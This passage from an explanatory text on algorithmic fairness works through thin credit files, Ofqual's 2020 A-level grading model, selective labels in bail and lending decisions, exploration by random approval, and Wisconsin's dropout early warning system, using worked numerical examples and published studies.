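The thin files give the lender less information about who will repay, so its estimates stay closer to the group average of 80%. If it requires a 90% chance of repayment, it approves 100 people with thick files and nobody with a thin one, although the two groups are equally creditworthy. If it requires only 70%, it approves all 200 people with thin files and half of those with thick files. At this lower cutoff, having less information leads to more approvals, but 40 of the borrowers with thin files will default.

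A more flexible model can make better use of the information in a credit file, but it cannot supply information the file lacks. Suppose two applicants have identical files, each showing one credit card opened six months ago, and one will repay while the other will not. Every formula that uses only those files has to give them the same score.

Blattner and Nelson tested whether the extra noise came from the scoring models or from the credit files. Most of it came from the limited information in the files, and much less came from problems with the models, such as not being able to use a borrower's race. In a simulation of the American mortgage market, making scores equally precise for all groups roughly halved the gaps in approval rates and in how often credit went to the wrong people. These estimates are less certain than the finding about the files because the simulation depends on assumptions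 about how lenders and borrowers behave.

The remedy is more information, such as records of rent, phone bills or bank transactions. But borrowers give up some privacy, and those who have often paid their rent late may find it harder to get a loan than before.

### How England graded pupils without exams

England's grades in 2020 had no label, because on March 18 the government cancelled the exams they were meant to predict. These included A levels, which pupils usually take at 18 and universities use to choose students. The education secretary directed Ofqual, the exam regulator, to ensure that the distribution of grades was similar to that of earlier years.

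Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020) describes two judgments that schools submitted about every pupil in every subject. One was the grade the pupil would most likely have got in the exam. The other was the pupil's rank among everyone at the school with the same grade. Ofqual asked for rankings because research had found that teachers are better at ranking pupils than at predicting their exact grades. In earlier studies, about half of teachers' predictions were right, a third were too high and a sixth were too low.

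The 2020 predictions were generous too. Teachers' grades would have raised the share of A*s, the top A-level grade, from 7.7% in 2019 to 13.9%, and the share of grades at A or above from 25.2% to 37.7%. Ofqual decided to replace most of the teachers' grades with grades from a statistical model.

For each school and subject, the model predicted the share of pupils who should get a given grade or better:

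P = c + r(q − p).

Here c is the share of the school's pupils who reached that grade in recent years, normally 2017 to 2019 for A levels. The next two terms adjust for prior attainment, which for A levels means results in GCSEs, the exams pupils take at about 16. The model used national data to estimate the share of this year's pupils who would reach the grade given their GCSE results (q), and the share of the school's earlier pupils who would have done so given theirs (p). If this year's class had better GCSE results than earlier classes, q was larger than p and the prediction rose. The adjustment was multiplied by r, the share of pupils with usable GCSE records in this year's class or in the earlier ones, whichever was lower.

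In Ofqual's own example, 42.7% of a school's earlier pupils got a B or better. The GCSE predictions were 43.7% for this year's class and 38.3% for the earlier pupils, and r was 0.89. The prediction was therefore

42.7% + 0.89 × (43.7% − 38.3%) = 47.5%.

The class had 35 pupils, so 17 of them would get a B or better. The model gave these grades to the top 17 pupils in the school's ranking, whatever grades their teachers had proposed. It assigned fails the same way. Four of the school's 89 earlier pupils had failed, and the model predicted that about 3% of this year's class would fail, so the pupil ranked last failed. A last step shifted the grade boundaries nationally to bring each subject's results close to the national prediction.

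Small classes were an exception because a few past results are a poor guide to the next ones. Ofqual measured size with the harmonic mean, an average that stays low if either of two numbers is low:

H = 2 / (1/pupils this year + 1/pupils in the earlier years).

If H was below 5, pupils got their teachers' grades. If it was above 15, the model alone set the school's grade distribution. In between, the two were blended, with the teachers' grades weighted by (15 − H)/10. For a class of 6 at a school with 12 earlier pupils, H is 8, so the teachers' grades had a weight of 70%.

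This exception affected some subjects far more than others. In mathematics, 71% of schools had classes large enough for the model alone to set the grade distribution. In German, only 2% did, and 70% of schools kept their teachers' grades.

### A strong pupil at a school with no top grades

Suppose a brilliant pupil is in a mathematics class of 20 at a school where none of the 60 pupils who took the subject in the past three years got an A*. Her GCSE results put her in the top 10% nationally, while her classmates and the earlier pupils are all in the 10% just above the median. Every pupil has usable GCSE records, so r is 1.

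In the national table that Ofqual used for its example, 36.1% of pupils in the top tenth got an A*, compared with 0.5% in the fifth. For this year's class, q is therefore (36.1% + 19 × 0.5%)/20, or about 2.3%. For the earlier pupils, p is 0.5%, and c is zero. The model predicts that

0% + 1 × (2.3% − 0.5%) = 1.8%

of the class should get an A*. In a class of 20, that is 0.36 of a pupil, which rounds to none. Her teacher may be certain that she deserves an A*, and may rank her first, but the school has no A* to give her. A shift in the national boundaries could still have lifted her over the line, but it would have had nothing to do with her own work.

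With two such pupils, the prediction would have been 0.71 of an A*, which rounds to one, so only the pupil ranked first would have got an A*. In a class of 3 at a school with 9 earlier pupils, H would have been 4.5 and she would have kept her teacher's grade.

All statistical scores rely on other people's records. But a credit score uses them mainly to interpret what the applicant has done, and a long history of paying on time can outweigh many other factors. In the grading model, the school's past results limited the grade any pupil could get, whatever the evidence about that pupil. Earnest's use of the default rate at an applicant's college had some of the same fault, as does a COMPAS question about crime among a defendant's friends and family, but in both cases the group's record was one input among several.

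### Whose grades fell

The exam boards issued the results on August 13. They had lowered 39.1% of the 718,276 A-level grades that teachers proposed, or about 281,000. Most of these fell by one grade, but 3.5% of all grades fell by two or more. The boards raised 2.2% of grades and left 58.7% unchanged.

Critics soon pointed out that private schools had done especially well. Ofqual's figures show how the share of grades at A or above changed.

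| Type of school | 2019 | 2020 | Change in percentage points |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Independent (private) | 43.9% | 48.6% | +4.7 |
| Secondary comprehensive | 19.8% | 21.8% | +2.0 |
| Academy | 23.6% | 25.3% | +1.7 |
| Secondary selective | 36.0% | 37.2% | +1.2 |
| Sixth-form and further education colleges | 20.5% | 20.8% | +0.3 |
| Other | 24.4% | 28.0% | +3.6 |

Small classes are the most likely explanation. Private schools tend to have more small classes, so more of their pupils kept the generous grades their teachers gave them. The model applied almost in full to large colleges, which are mostly state-funded. Ofqual noted that results by type of school vary in normal years and that the mix of pupils changes. But between 2018 and 2019, no type of school had gained more than 0.8 points.

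Private schools gained more than twice as many percentage points as comprehensives, which are state schools that admit pupils of all abilities. But relative to their 2019 results, both types gained about 10%, while the colleges gained less than 2%, so on these figures the college students have the strongest complaint.

The exception for small classes was a neutral rule with a reasonable statistical purpose, but it favored schools that could afford small classes, much as a neutral lending rule can have a disparate impact. Ofqual had considered offsetting the extra generosity by lowering everyone else's grades, but rejected this because it would have harmed pupils in large classes even more.

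### Ofqual's equality analysis and the critics' case

Ofqual checked whether the model had treated any group of pupils unfairly. It compared the gaps in grades between groups in 2020 with those in 2018 and 2019, when pupils had sat exams, and concluded that there was no evidence of bias.

Its figures mostly support a narrow version of that claim. Among pupils eligible for free school meals, a common measure of poverty in England, 18.0% of grades were A or above, compared with 25.1% for other pupils. That 7.1-point gap was slightly wider than in 2019 (6.1 points) or 2018 (6.7 points). The gap in grades at C or above between the most and least deprived thirds of pupils narrowed from 7.7 points to 6.4.

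Ofqual also compared pupils with similar GCSE results and backgrounds. Only one change passed its threshold for importance. Boys had scored about a tenth of a grade higher than similar girls in 2019, and this advantage disappeared in 2020. Ofqual said the decline had begun before the pandemic, but the drop in 2020 was more than twice the previous year's. Teachers' rankings may have favored girls more than exams did.

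Reporters and officials also argued about which pupils had lost most compared with their teachers' grades, and the answer depends on the grade. The share of grades from A* to C fell more for poorer pupils, according to Schools Week's *Exams 2020 no evidence poorer pupils disadvantaged concludes Ofqual*. But Ofqual's *Differences between CAGs and final grades by socio-economic group* (2020) reported larger adjustments for better-off pupils at A* and A. Neither comparison proves bias, because teachers may have been more generous to one group than the other at particular grades.

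The analysis treated the gaps of earlier years as the standard, so a model that exactly reproduced an unfair gap would have passed. This was a sensible way to check whether the new process had made inequality worse, but it could not show that the grades were fair.

It also could not detect mistakes about individuals that cancel out. Suppose two pupils from poor families attend different schools, and the first would have earned an A in the exam and the second a C. If the model gives the first a C because her school has a weak record, and the second an A because his school has a strong one, the average for poor pupils and the national number of As stay the same. Both pupils still have the wrong grade, and the first may lose a university place.

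Charles Falconer, a former Lord Chancellor, made a similar legal argument. The law that established Ofqual requires grades to give a reliable indication of a student's knowledge, skills and understanding. A student's place in a ranking, combined with the results of people who left the school years ago, is weak evidence of what that student knows.

Ofqual reasonably replied that exam grades are uncertain too. Two examiners can mark the same paper differently, and Ofqual found that its model was about as accurate as ordinary marking is consistent. In a test on 2019 data, which left out schools with fewer than 10 entries, the model came within one grade of the real result for more than 90% of pupils in 51 of 55 A-level subjects. But the test assumed that schools would rank their pupils correctly, so it overstated the model's accuracy. Even a one-grade error can make someone miss out on a university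 place. A pupil who is unlucky with their examiner has at least sat the exam, and can ask for the paper to be marked again.

### Withdrawal, and the trouble with teachers' grades

Pupils protested, and several began legal action. On August 17, four days after the results came out, Ofqual told the exam boards to reissue them. Each pupil got the higher of the teacher's grade and the calculated one, as Ofqual's *Grading gaps in summer 2020* recounts. About 15,000 applicants who had missed the grades for their first-choice university now met them, and some popular universities ran short of places.

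The new grades removed the limit on strong pupils at weak schools, but they were not clearly more accurate. *An evaluation of centre assessment grades from summer 2020* (Stratton, Zanin and Noden, 2021) describes teachers' grades as schools' best judgment of what pupils would have achieved in the exams. In Ofqual's interviews with more than 50 school staff, some described setting grades by starting from the school's past results, while others had begun with individual pupils and adjusted the grades afterwards. Almost all of the staff had predicted how a pupil would do on a good day, although every year some pupils have a bad day.

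Generous grading would have mattered less if every school had been equally generous. Suppose two schools each have 10 pupils on the border between a B and an A, and half of such pupils normally get the A. The strict school awards 5 As and the generous one awards 10. Five pupils at the strict school then have lower grades than equally good pupils at the other, with whom they may be competing for university places. The model was meant to prevent this disparity, and Ofqual had no time to train teachers to a common standard instead.

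Nobody can say how many pupils ended up with the wrong grade, because there were no exam results to compare the grades with. Ofqual later studied candidates whose two sets of grades differed by three grades. It found that no group was systematically and substantially more likely to be among them, but it could not tell which set was more accurate. Pupils received the higher of their two grades, so any error in their favor remained. The roughly 2% of grades that the model had raised above the teachers' proposals stood, as did the As at the generous school.

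## Outcomes that are never observed in bail and lending

Unlike Ofqual in 2020, lenders and courts observe outcomes for some people, and their own decisions determine which people. A lender never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid the loan, and a court never learns whether a defendant it jailed would have skipped a hearing. Outcomes that exist only for people who received one of the possible decisions are called **selective labels**.

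Court records can hide the fact that an outcome was never observed. Guards bring jailed defendants to every hearing, so the records may show perfect attendance. *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026) points out that this reflects the decision to detain, not the defendants' tendency to appear. A model trained on such records without correction would learn that the defendants judges trusted least are the most likely to appear in court.

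Unlike courts and lenders, Wisconsin could see the outcome for almost everyone, because it knew whether pupils graduated, flagged or not. But help from the school may have changed the result. Suppose 60 of 100 struggling pupils would graduate on their own, and tutoring raises the number to 80. A model trained on these pupils would give similar ones an 80% chance of graduating, and a school that trusted it might decide they didn't need a tutor. College admissions are more like lending, because a college never sees the grades a rejected applicant would have earned there.

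### Why a lender's own records look fair

Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply for a loan.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Would repay | 60 | 50 |
| Approved | 50 | 20 |
| Approved and repay | 45 | 18 |
| Repayment rate among approved borrowers | 90% | 90% |
| Approval rate among people who would repay | 75% | 36% |

The lender can't see the second or last row. In its records, approved borrowers repay equally often in both groups, which satisfies predictive parity. But the lender approved 45 of the 60 good applicants in group 1 and only 18 of the 50 in group 2. It rejected the other 15 and 32, so the repayment data doesn't include them.

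The last row is the comparison that equal opportunity requires. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, show that a lender who makes this comparison using only approved people will always find perfect equality. Among approved people who repay, the share who were approved is 100% in every group:

P(approved | would repay, approved) = 1.

More data of the same kind would not help. The researchers also studied the share of each group that would repay and the share of correct decisions in each group. For both measures, the gap between groups can be zero among approved people but large among all applicants.

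Measuring demographic parity requires no repayment data, but approval rates of 50% for one group and 20% for another don't show how many of the people refused would have repaid.

### Filling the gaps with predictions

One remedy is to predict whether the refused applicants would have repaid and treat the predictions as outcomes. In the example, 15 of the 50 people refused in group 1 would have repaid, as would 32 of the 80 refused in group 2. Suppose the lender's model predicts the correct total of 15 for group 1 but only 8 for group 2.

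The lender now counts 18 + 8 = 26 good applicants in group 2 instead of 50. It approved 18 of them, or 69%, compared with 75% in group 1. Because the lender was too pessimistic about the people it refused, the gap in approval rates for good applicants appears to be 6 percentage points instead of 39, and its treatment of group 2 looks much fairer than it was. The same error makes group 2 look much less creditworthy. Its share of repayers appears to be 26% instead of 50%, so the gap with group 1 grows from 10 points to 34.

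Valdrighi and colleagues give the general formulas. Let r be a group's refusal rate, and let e be the average prediction error among the people refused, meaning the predicted share of repayers minus the true share. For the gap in creditworthiness,

measured gap = true gap + (r₁e₁ − r₂e₂).

In the example, e₁ is 0 and e₂ is 10% − 40%, or −30 points. The measured gap is therefore 10 + (0 + 0.8 × 30) = 34 points.

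For equal opportunity, let m be the share of the whole group that the lender counts as repayers after it fills the gaps. Then in each group,

measured approval rate = true approval rate × (1 − re/m).

For group 2 this gives 36% × (1 + 0.8 × 0.30/0.26), or 69%. In both formulas the error is multiplied by the refusal rate, so a model that is equally wrong about both groups still distorts the comparison if the lender refuses one group more often. A lender can reduce the distortion by predicting better or refusing fewer people, but it can't measure the error directly because that would require the missing outcomes.

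### What judges know and the records leave out

Predictions about refused or jailed people are often wrong in a consistent direction, because whoever made the original decision may have known something that isn't in the data. Suppose 100 defendants have identical records. In court, judges notice that 60 of them have a relative who promises to bring them back. They release those 60, of whom 6 miss their court date, and jail the other 40, of whom 16 would have missed it.

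A model trained on the released defendants would estimate a 10% risk for anyone with this record, although the true figure for all 100 is 22%. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) explains that such a model estimates behavior only among people about whom a human expert has already made a particular judgment, which is narrower than what people assume it estimates. If a court used the model to release all 100 defendants, more than twice as many would miss court dates as the model predicted.

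### Comparing strict and lenient judges in New York

In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) tried to get around this problem in a study of bail in New York City. Judges there differ in how many people they release, and which judge a defendant gets is close to random. The lenient judges' cases therefore show how some defendants behave when released even though a strict judge would have jailed them.

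In an invented example, lenient and strict judges each receive 1,000 similar cases.

| | Released | Missed court |
|---|---:|---:|
| Lenient judges | 800 | 120 |
| Strict judges | 700 | 90 |
| Lenient judges' releases, minus the 100 that an algorithm ranks riskiest | 700 | 70 |

The last row starts with the 800 people whom the lenient judges released. The algorithm picks 100 of them to jail, 50 of whom had missed court. That leaves as many people free as under the strict judges, with 20 fewer missed court dates. Because the outcomes of all 800 are known, the comparison doesn't require guessing what anyone in jail would have done.

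Kleinberg and colleagues estimated that, in one simulation, an algorithm could reduce crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or reduce jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. "Crime" mainly means failing to appear in court, the risk that New York law required judges to consider. They also found reductions in every category of crime they examined, including violent crime. This partly answers the objection that judges may be trying to prevent something other than what the algorithm predicts.

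These figures depend on the comparison in the table and on estimates of how jailed defendants would have behaved if released. The researchers needed those estimates because an algorithm can't cut jailing by 41.9% without releasing many people whom judges jailed. If an algorithm would release 50 such people, then without further assumptions anywhere from none to all of them might miss court. D’Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes the same difficulty at a microlending company. Repayment records made it easy to check an algorithm when it refused applicants whom loan officers had approved, but there were no such records for applicants the officers had refused.

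The comparison between judges also rests on two assumptions that may be wrong. The first is that lenient and strict judges differ in how many people they release, but not in how well they judge risk. If lenient judges are better at noticing who has a reliable relative, the people they release are safer than their records suggest, and the algorithm gets credit for the judges' skill. The second is that a person's behavior depends only on whether they are released, and not on how they were released or on what happens to everyone else. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* notes that people who post bail have a financial reason to return to court, so their attendance may not predict whether they would return if released without payment.

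Later research supports the more modest conclusion that some judges make avoidable mistakes. The economist Ashesh Rambachan estimated that at least 20% of judges in New York City make systematic errors about the risk of misconduct given defendants' characteristics, according to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*. This estimate is a minimum, so it doesn't show that the other judges were accurate. It also doesn't show that an algorithm should replace judges.

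### Two findings about race

Kleinberg and colleagues reported that an algorithm could achieve these gains while reducing racial disparities. This is possible if the designers aim for it, but an algorithm that simply ranks defendants by risk won't necessarily reduce disparities.

Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2020), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*, reached a less encouraging result with New York data. They asked whether an algorithm would recommend release equally often for Black and white defendants who would behave the same way if released. Answering this requires knowing how jailed defendants would have behaved if released, or at least how they would have behaved on average.

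Arnold and colleagues estimated those averages by projecting the misconduct rate for a judge who released almost everyone. Suppose judges who release 60%, 70% and 80% of Black defendants see misconduct among 20%, 22% and 24% of the people they release. If the pattern continues in a straight line, a judge who released everyone would see 28%. The researchers made this projection separately for Black and white defendants. They also projected the share of defendants who would commit misconduct but whom the algorithm would recommend for release. These estimates give the algorithm's release rates for people who would and would not commit misconduct.

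"Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms" found that an algorithm recommended release 8 percentage points more often for white defendants than for Black defendants with the same potential for misconduct, although it did not use race. This difference accounted for 77% of the total racial gap in its recommendations. A simpler model, based on a widely used pretrial risk tool, had a similar gap. Most of the difference came from defendants who would commit misconduct if released, because the algorithm was more likely to mistakenly recommend release for those who were white.

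Both findings can be true, because an algorithm may jail fewer Black defendants than judges do and still be more lenient toward white defendants who pose the same threat. Arnold and colleagues call this gap discrimination, but their definition includes gaps that arise from accurate predictions. As in the COMPAS dispute, defenders of a single cutoff would want more evidence before calling the algorithm unfair. The estimates also depend on whether the pattern continues beyond the most lenient judges, since defendants whom every judge jails may be much riskier than a straight-line extrapolation predicts.

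### How a cutoff preserves its own mistakes

A lender whose software makes every decision knows every fact used in those decisions, so hidden information isn't a problem. But if the software applies a fixed cutoff, the lender has no repayment outcomes for applicants below it.

Suppose a lender makes money when at least 70% of borrowers repay, and it rejects applicants who score below 650. Suppose also that 80% of applicants who score between 600 and 650 would repay. The cutoff is too high, but the lender can't see this because it never lends to those applicants, and the loans it does make go well. It would have noticed a cutoff that was too low, because too many borrowers would have defaulted.

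Kilbertus, Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues (2019) proved in *Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions* that a lender whose first rule is too strict can never reach the best rule through "non-exploring" updates alone, however many loans it makes. An update is non-exploring if the new rule refuses everyone the old rule refused. If the chance of an exploring update is at most 1% in each of 20 rounds, the lender is more than 80% likely to still have the wrong rule at the end. Many learning algorithms change their rule only when they find errors in the data, so a cautious lender with no defaults may never change its rule.

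This proof doesn't cover a lender whose model extends the pattern among approved borrowers to people below the cutoff. Such a lender might lower its cutoff, but it would be guessing whether those people would repay. Kilbertus and colleagues simulated this kind of lender using the 2003 credit scores and a population that was 80% white and 20% Black. The simulated bank picked a starting cutoff, recorded who repaid, fitted a model to those records and then used the model to decide whom to approve. Each test drew 10,000 scores, so a shortage of data can't explain the results.

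When the starting cutoff was 650 or higher, the resulting decisions were essentially useless to the bank. Lower starting cutoffs could lead to almost the best possible decisions. The useless rules did satisfy demographic parity, but a rule that approves everyone or no one also satisfies it.

### Approving some applicants at random

Kilbertus and colleagues propose solving this problem by giving every kind of applicant some chance of approval. Suppose the lender in the example has 1,000 applicants with scores between 600 and 650 and approves 10% of them at random. Each approved applicant represents ten similar ones, so if 80 of the 100 repay, the lender can estimate that about 800 of the 1,000 would, which gives it good reason to lower its cutoff.

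In general, the lender divides each recorded result by the probability that it would approve that person, to correct for some kinds of people being rare among its borrowers. Kilbertus and colleagues proved that a lender that learns this way can get as close as it likes to the best rule, even though it sees outcomes only for the people it approves. The lottery need not be strictly random, and approving every tenth applicant would also work.

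The cost of this information depends on how many test loans are repaid. With a break-even repayment rate of 70%, the lender might earn $30 on each repaid loan and lose $70 on each default. If 80 of the 100 test loans are repaid, it earns $1,000. If only 50 are repaid, it loses $2,000 and learns that its cutoff was sensible. Fewer test loans would cost less but give a less certain answer. If the lender approved only 1% of the group, each of the 10 borrowers would represent 100 applicants, so one extra default would change the estimated number of defaults by 100.

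Lee, Padh and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness under uncertainty in sequential decisions*, suggest giving people a better chance of approval when the model is less certain about them. This would help many applicants from groups that lenders have historically excluded, whose limited credit histories make predictions unreliable. In their simulations, a simple version of this approach improved some measures of fairness without reducing the decision maker's expected gains. They also point out that random approval can take a long time to show a benefit. In the experiments by Kilbertus and colleagues, it didn't outperform fixed rules until the 50th round.

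Valdrighi and colleagues combined random approval with predictions for the people refused. Their algorithm checks its predictions on people accepted in earlier rounds, giving more weight to those who resemble the people it now refuses. The method also discourages refusing kinds of people who have rarely been accepted, because its errors about them can't be measured.

They tested it in three simulations that began with real data but used invented rules for how people change over time. The lending simulation used credit scores, the bail simulation used the COMPAS data, and the school simulation used results from a Brazilian national exam to choose students for a preparatory course. The table shows the average gap between groups, where 0.05 means 5 percentage points.

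| Simulation | What the gap measures | Four existing methods | New algorithm | Method that knew all outcomes |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Lending | Approval rate among people who would repay | 0.30–0.41 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Bail | Share of correct decisions | 0.06–0.13 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| School | Share who would pass the exam | 0.14–0.18 | 0.12 | 0.12 |

The improvement in lending is large, but the new algorithm was compared with methods that were easy to beat. Three of the four existing methods tried to be fair using only data on accepted people, among whom the equal opportunity gap is always zero, so they had nothing to correct. The fourth only tried to earn as much as possible. Fairness also cost the lender money. Every lender started with 1,000 units, and the new algorithm finished with about 1,246, compared with 1,625 to 1,630 for the existing methods.

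In the bail simulation, releasing someone who reoffended lost nine times as many units as a successful release gained. No method finished with more than the 1,000 units it started with, and the one that finished with exactly 1,000 did so by jailing everyone. That outcome reflects the penalty the researchers chose more than it reflects real defendants. In the school simulation, no method reached the target gap of 0.05.

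### Experimenting with loans and with bail

A random loan approval gives someone a loan they asked for and would otherwise not have got. The lender chooses to take on much of the risk. Borrowers who default can still be harmed, since they are left with debts and a damaged credit file, but the lender can limit this by starting with small loans. It also doesn't have to refuse anyone it expects to repay, because it can approve everyone above the cutoff and choose at random only among the rest.

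There is a case for requiring lenders to run such experiments, because they can reveal errors that lenders otherwise don't see. D'Amour observes that these unseen errors mostly hurt applicants, while the errors a lender can see, which are defaults, mostly hurt the lender.

The main objection to a lottery is that two people with identical files can get different decisions. Lee and colleagues warn that this could break European anti-discrimination law in some circumstances, and that customers may find an unfamiliar lottery unfair. The objection is not very strong when the lender would otherwise refuse both people, which treats them alike but helps neither. American lenders would have to be careful about who gets better odds. They could favor people with little credit history without considering race, but giving a racial group better odds because they had less data on it would treat applicants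 differently by race.

Experiments with bail are much harder to defend. If a court releases someone at random and that person attacks a stranger, the victim never agreed to the risk. Jailing people at random would be worse, because the court would be locking up defendants it considers safe, just to collect data. Kilbertus and colleagues regard releasing defendants by a coin flip as unethical, and say that random decisions in criminal justice need a wider ethical debate.

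But refusing to experiment also harms people, since those whom a court jails needlessly never appear in its data as mistakes. The New York studies offer one way to learn about them without adding risk, because the court already assigns judges to defendants at random and researchers only have to study the results.

Another way is to randomize whether judges see a risk score and leave the decision to them, as the trials in Utah and Wisconsin did. This allows an exact comparison even though the outcomes of jailed defendants are missing. For example, 1,000 defendants could go before judges who see a risk score and another 1,000 before judges who don't.

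| | Released | Returned to court | Missed court |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Judges see the score | 700 | 600 | 100 |
| Judges do not see it | 650 | 540 | 110 |

Because the halves were chosen at random, about the same number of people in each, N, would return to court if released. The judges who saw the score needlessly jailed N − 600 people, and those who didn't see it needlessly jailed N − 540. Seeing the score therefore prevented about 60 needless detentions, whatever N is.

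The trial can't reveal N, so nobody learns how many people the court still jails for no reason. It also can't fully show how well the algorithm would do on its own, because the algorithm might release people whom judges in both halves of the trial would jail. To find out, a court would have to release some of those people. The most defensible way would be to add releases but never detentions, and to include only people charged with minor, nonviolent offenses.

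## What schools and judges do with risk scores

Lending software can approve a loan as soon as it computes a score. In schools and courts, a person usually decides what to do with the score, so even an accurate prediction improves outcomes only if that person acts on it and the action helps.

Suppose a school correctly flags 100 pupils who are likely to drop out. Its counselors find time to see 40 of them, and the meetings raise a pupil's chance of graduating by 10 percentage points, so about 4 more pupils graduate. If the counselors see nobody, or the meetings don't work, no more pupils graduate than before. If the counselors mostly see pupils whose parents phone the school, a score with equal error rates for rich and poor pupils may still help mainly the rich ones.

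### Wisconsin's dropout predictions

Wisconsin, home of the Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS), has one of the highest graduation rates in the United States but also one of the widest racial gaps. In 2019–20, more than 94% of white pupils graduated on time, compared with 75% of Black pupils. Officials hoped early warnings would help close the gap.

DEWS made predictions for pupils in grades 5 to 8. According to Perdomo and colleagues, it used more than 40 facts about each pupil and their school, including the pupil's race, sex and family income, the school's size, and the share of the pupil's year group who were not white. The state trained a new model for each grade every year. The main users were high school counselors, who looked at the eighth-grade scores when a new class arrived.

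Perdomo and colleagues checked the predictions for about 215,000 eighth graders against their later graduation records. Nearly 97% of pupils labeled low risk graduated on time, compared with 83% of those labeled moderate risk and fewer than 70% of those labeled high risk. For a randomly chosen graduate and non-graduate, the score would give the non-graduate the higher risk about 80% of the time.

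However, DEWS greatly underestimated pupils' chances of graduating. Among white pupils whom it gave about a 35% chance, about 80% graduated. This does little harm if a counselor uses the scores only to decide whom to see first, but it could badly mislead a parent or teacher who takes the number literally.

### False alarms by race

In April 2023 Todd Feathers reported in The Markup, an American news site, that the system's false alarm rate was 42 percentage points higher for Black pupils than for white ones. The figure came from an internal analysis that the state completed in 2021. Feathers reported that the state had not told schools about the finding and did not appear to have changed the model.

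The Markup explained the false alarm rate as how often pupils graduated on time after DEWS had predicted they would not. Its figure is more likely a gap in false positive rates, meaning the share of graduates who had been flagged. The Markup's wording suggests the share of flags that were wrong, but data from Perdomo and colleagues suggest that flags were, if anything, more reliable for pupils who were not white. An invented example with Wisconsin's graduation rates shows how much the two measures can differ.

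| | White pupils | Black pupils |
|---|---:|---:|
| Pupils | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Graduate on time | 940 | 750 |
| Flagged | 60 | 500 |
| Flagged, but graduate | 45 | 300 |
| Share of flags that are wrong | 75% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 5% | 40% |

As with COMPAS, false positive rates can differ widely between groups even when a flag is more reliable for the group that is flagged more often.

Perdomo and colleagues pointed out a different racial problem. Among pupils with the same 80% chance of graduating, white pupils scored about 35 and other pupils about 60. A school that helped the lowest-scoring pupils first would therefore reach white pupils before others at equal risk. Correcting this would mean flagging more Black and Hispanic pupils, or fewer white ones, and would probably widen the gap that The Markup reported.

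Which complaint matters more depends on whether flagging pupils gets them help or lowers their teachers' expectations. In The Markup's *We're Not Living a Predicted Life* (2023), Black students from Wisconsin wrote that it felt wrong for their skin color to count toward a high-risk label, especially as the algorithm was often wrong. They objected to being treated differently because of their race (disparate treatment), and better help for flagged pupils would not change that.

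In September 2023, soon after the reporting, the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, used Wisconsin as an example in a report on civil rights law. The group argued that existing laws should protect pupils from racial discrimination but were failing to do so (García Mathewson, 2023, *Dropout Risk System Under Scrutiny After The Markup Report*).

### Did the warnings help anyone graduate?

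Perdomo and colleagues estimated the label's effect on graduation with a regression discontinuity, which compares people just on either side of a cutoff. Simply comparing pupils with and without a high-risk label wouldn't isolate that effect, because those labelled high risk were less likely to graduate to begin with. The cutoff was 78.5, so a pupil whose score plus margin of error came to 78.4 got a high-risk label, while an almost identical pupil at 78.6 got a moderate one. If graduation rates jump at the cutoff, the label is probably the reason.

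| Change of label | Pupils near the cutoff | Estimated effect on graduation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Moderate to high risk | 1,888 | +4.8 points | −2.0 to +11.6 |
| Low to moderate risk | 2,746 | +2.2 points | −2.7 to +7.1 |

An effect of 4.8 points would be valuable. Wisconsin has about 65,000 pupils in each grade, so if the effect were the same for all of the 11% labelled high-risk, about 340 more pupils would graduate each year. But the data are also consistent with no effect or a small harmful one. The Markup, relying on an earlier draft of the study, had reported that the system made no difference, a stronger conclusion than the later version supports.

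The estimate applies to pupils near the cutoff, and those with much lower scores may be harder to help. It compares high-risk pupils with moderate-risk pupils, who may have received some attention too. Low usage only partly explains the weak result, because the analysis was limited to the roughly two thirds of districts that logged on to the system at least once a year.

The weak point was probably what happened after someone logged on to DEWS. Wisconsin provided training and online guides, but Perdomo and colleagues suggest that schools may have lacked the guidance and money to help students effectively after a warning. The state stopped running DEWS in 2023, the year of both the investigation and the study, but the timing alone doesn't show that either led to the decision.

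In 2014 the US Department of Education randomly assigned about half of 73 Midwestern schools to use an early warning system. A year later, those schools had slightly less chronic absence than the others, but no fewer suspensions or low grades. A trial in 41 schools had similar results after two years. By contrast, a program at Georgia State University raised graduation rates by 7 percentage points in a six-year randomized trial, according to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*. The program used data to guide student advising, so students got an adviser's help as well as a prediction.

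### Helping schools instead of individual pupils

Perdomo and colleagues argue that Wisconsin could have done about as well without individual scores. They trained one model on everything known about each pupil and another only on facts about the pupil's school and district, such as average test scores and local income. Among the 11% of pupils each model ranked most at risk, 61% of those chosen with individual data graduated on time, compared with 68% of those chosen with only school and district data.

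The individual model is more accurate, but the researchers say the difference hardly matters for deciding whom to help. Suppose a program adds 5 percentage points to the graduation chance of any pupil whose chance is 95% or lower. Giving it to 1,000 such pupils then produces 50 more graduates, whether 61% or 68% of them would have graduated anyway.

Targeting schools rather than individual pupils works in Wisconsin because pupils at high risk of dropping out are concentrated in a few poor urban districts. Five of the state's more than 500 high schools account for 10% of its dropouts. This approach also allows help that cannot be assigned using individual scores, such as smaller classes or better buildings. The researchers warn against assuming that it would work in a place like New York City.

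The argument depends heavily on the assumption that the program helps all pupils equally. If tutoring works best for pupils who are far behind, the individual model would find more of them. Pupils chosen with individual data had average test scores 1.1 standard deviations below the state average, compared with 0.7 for those chosen by school. The researchers think pupils closer to the graduation standard might respond better, which would favor their proposal, but they have no direct evidence. A school-based program would also miss struggling pupils at good schools. In the test data, 10% of pupils had a predicted chance of graduating below 90% but were not in the group chosen by school.

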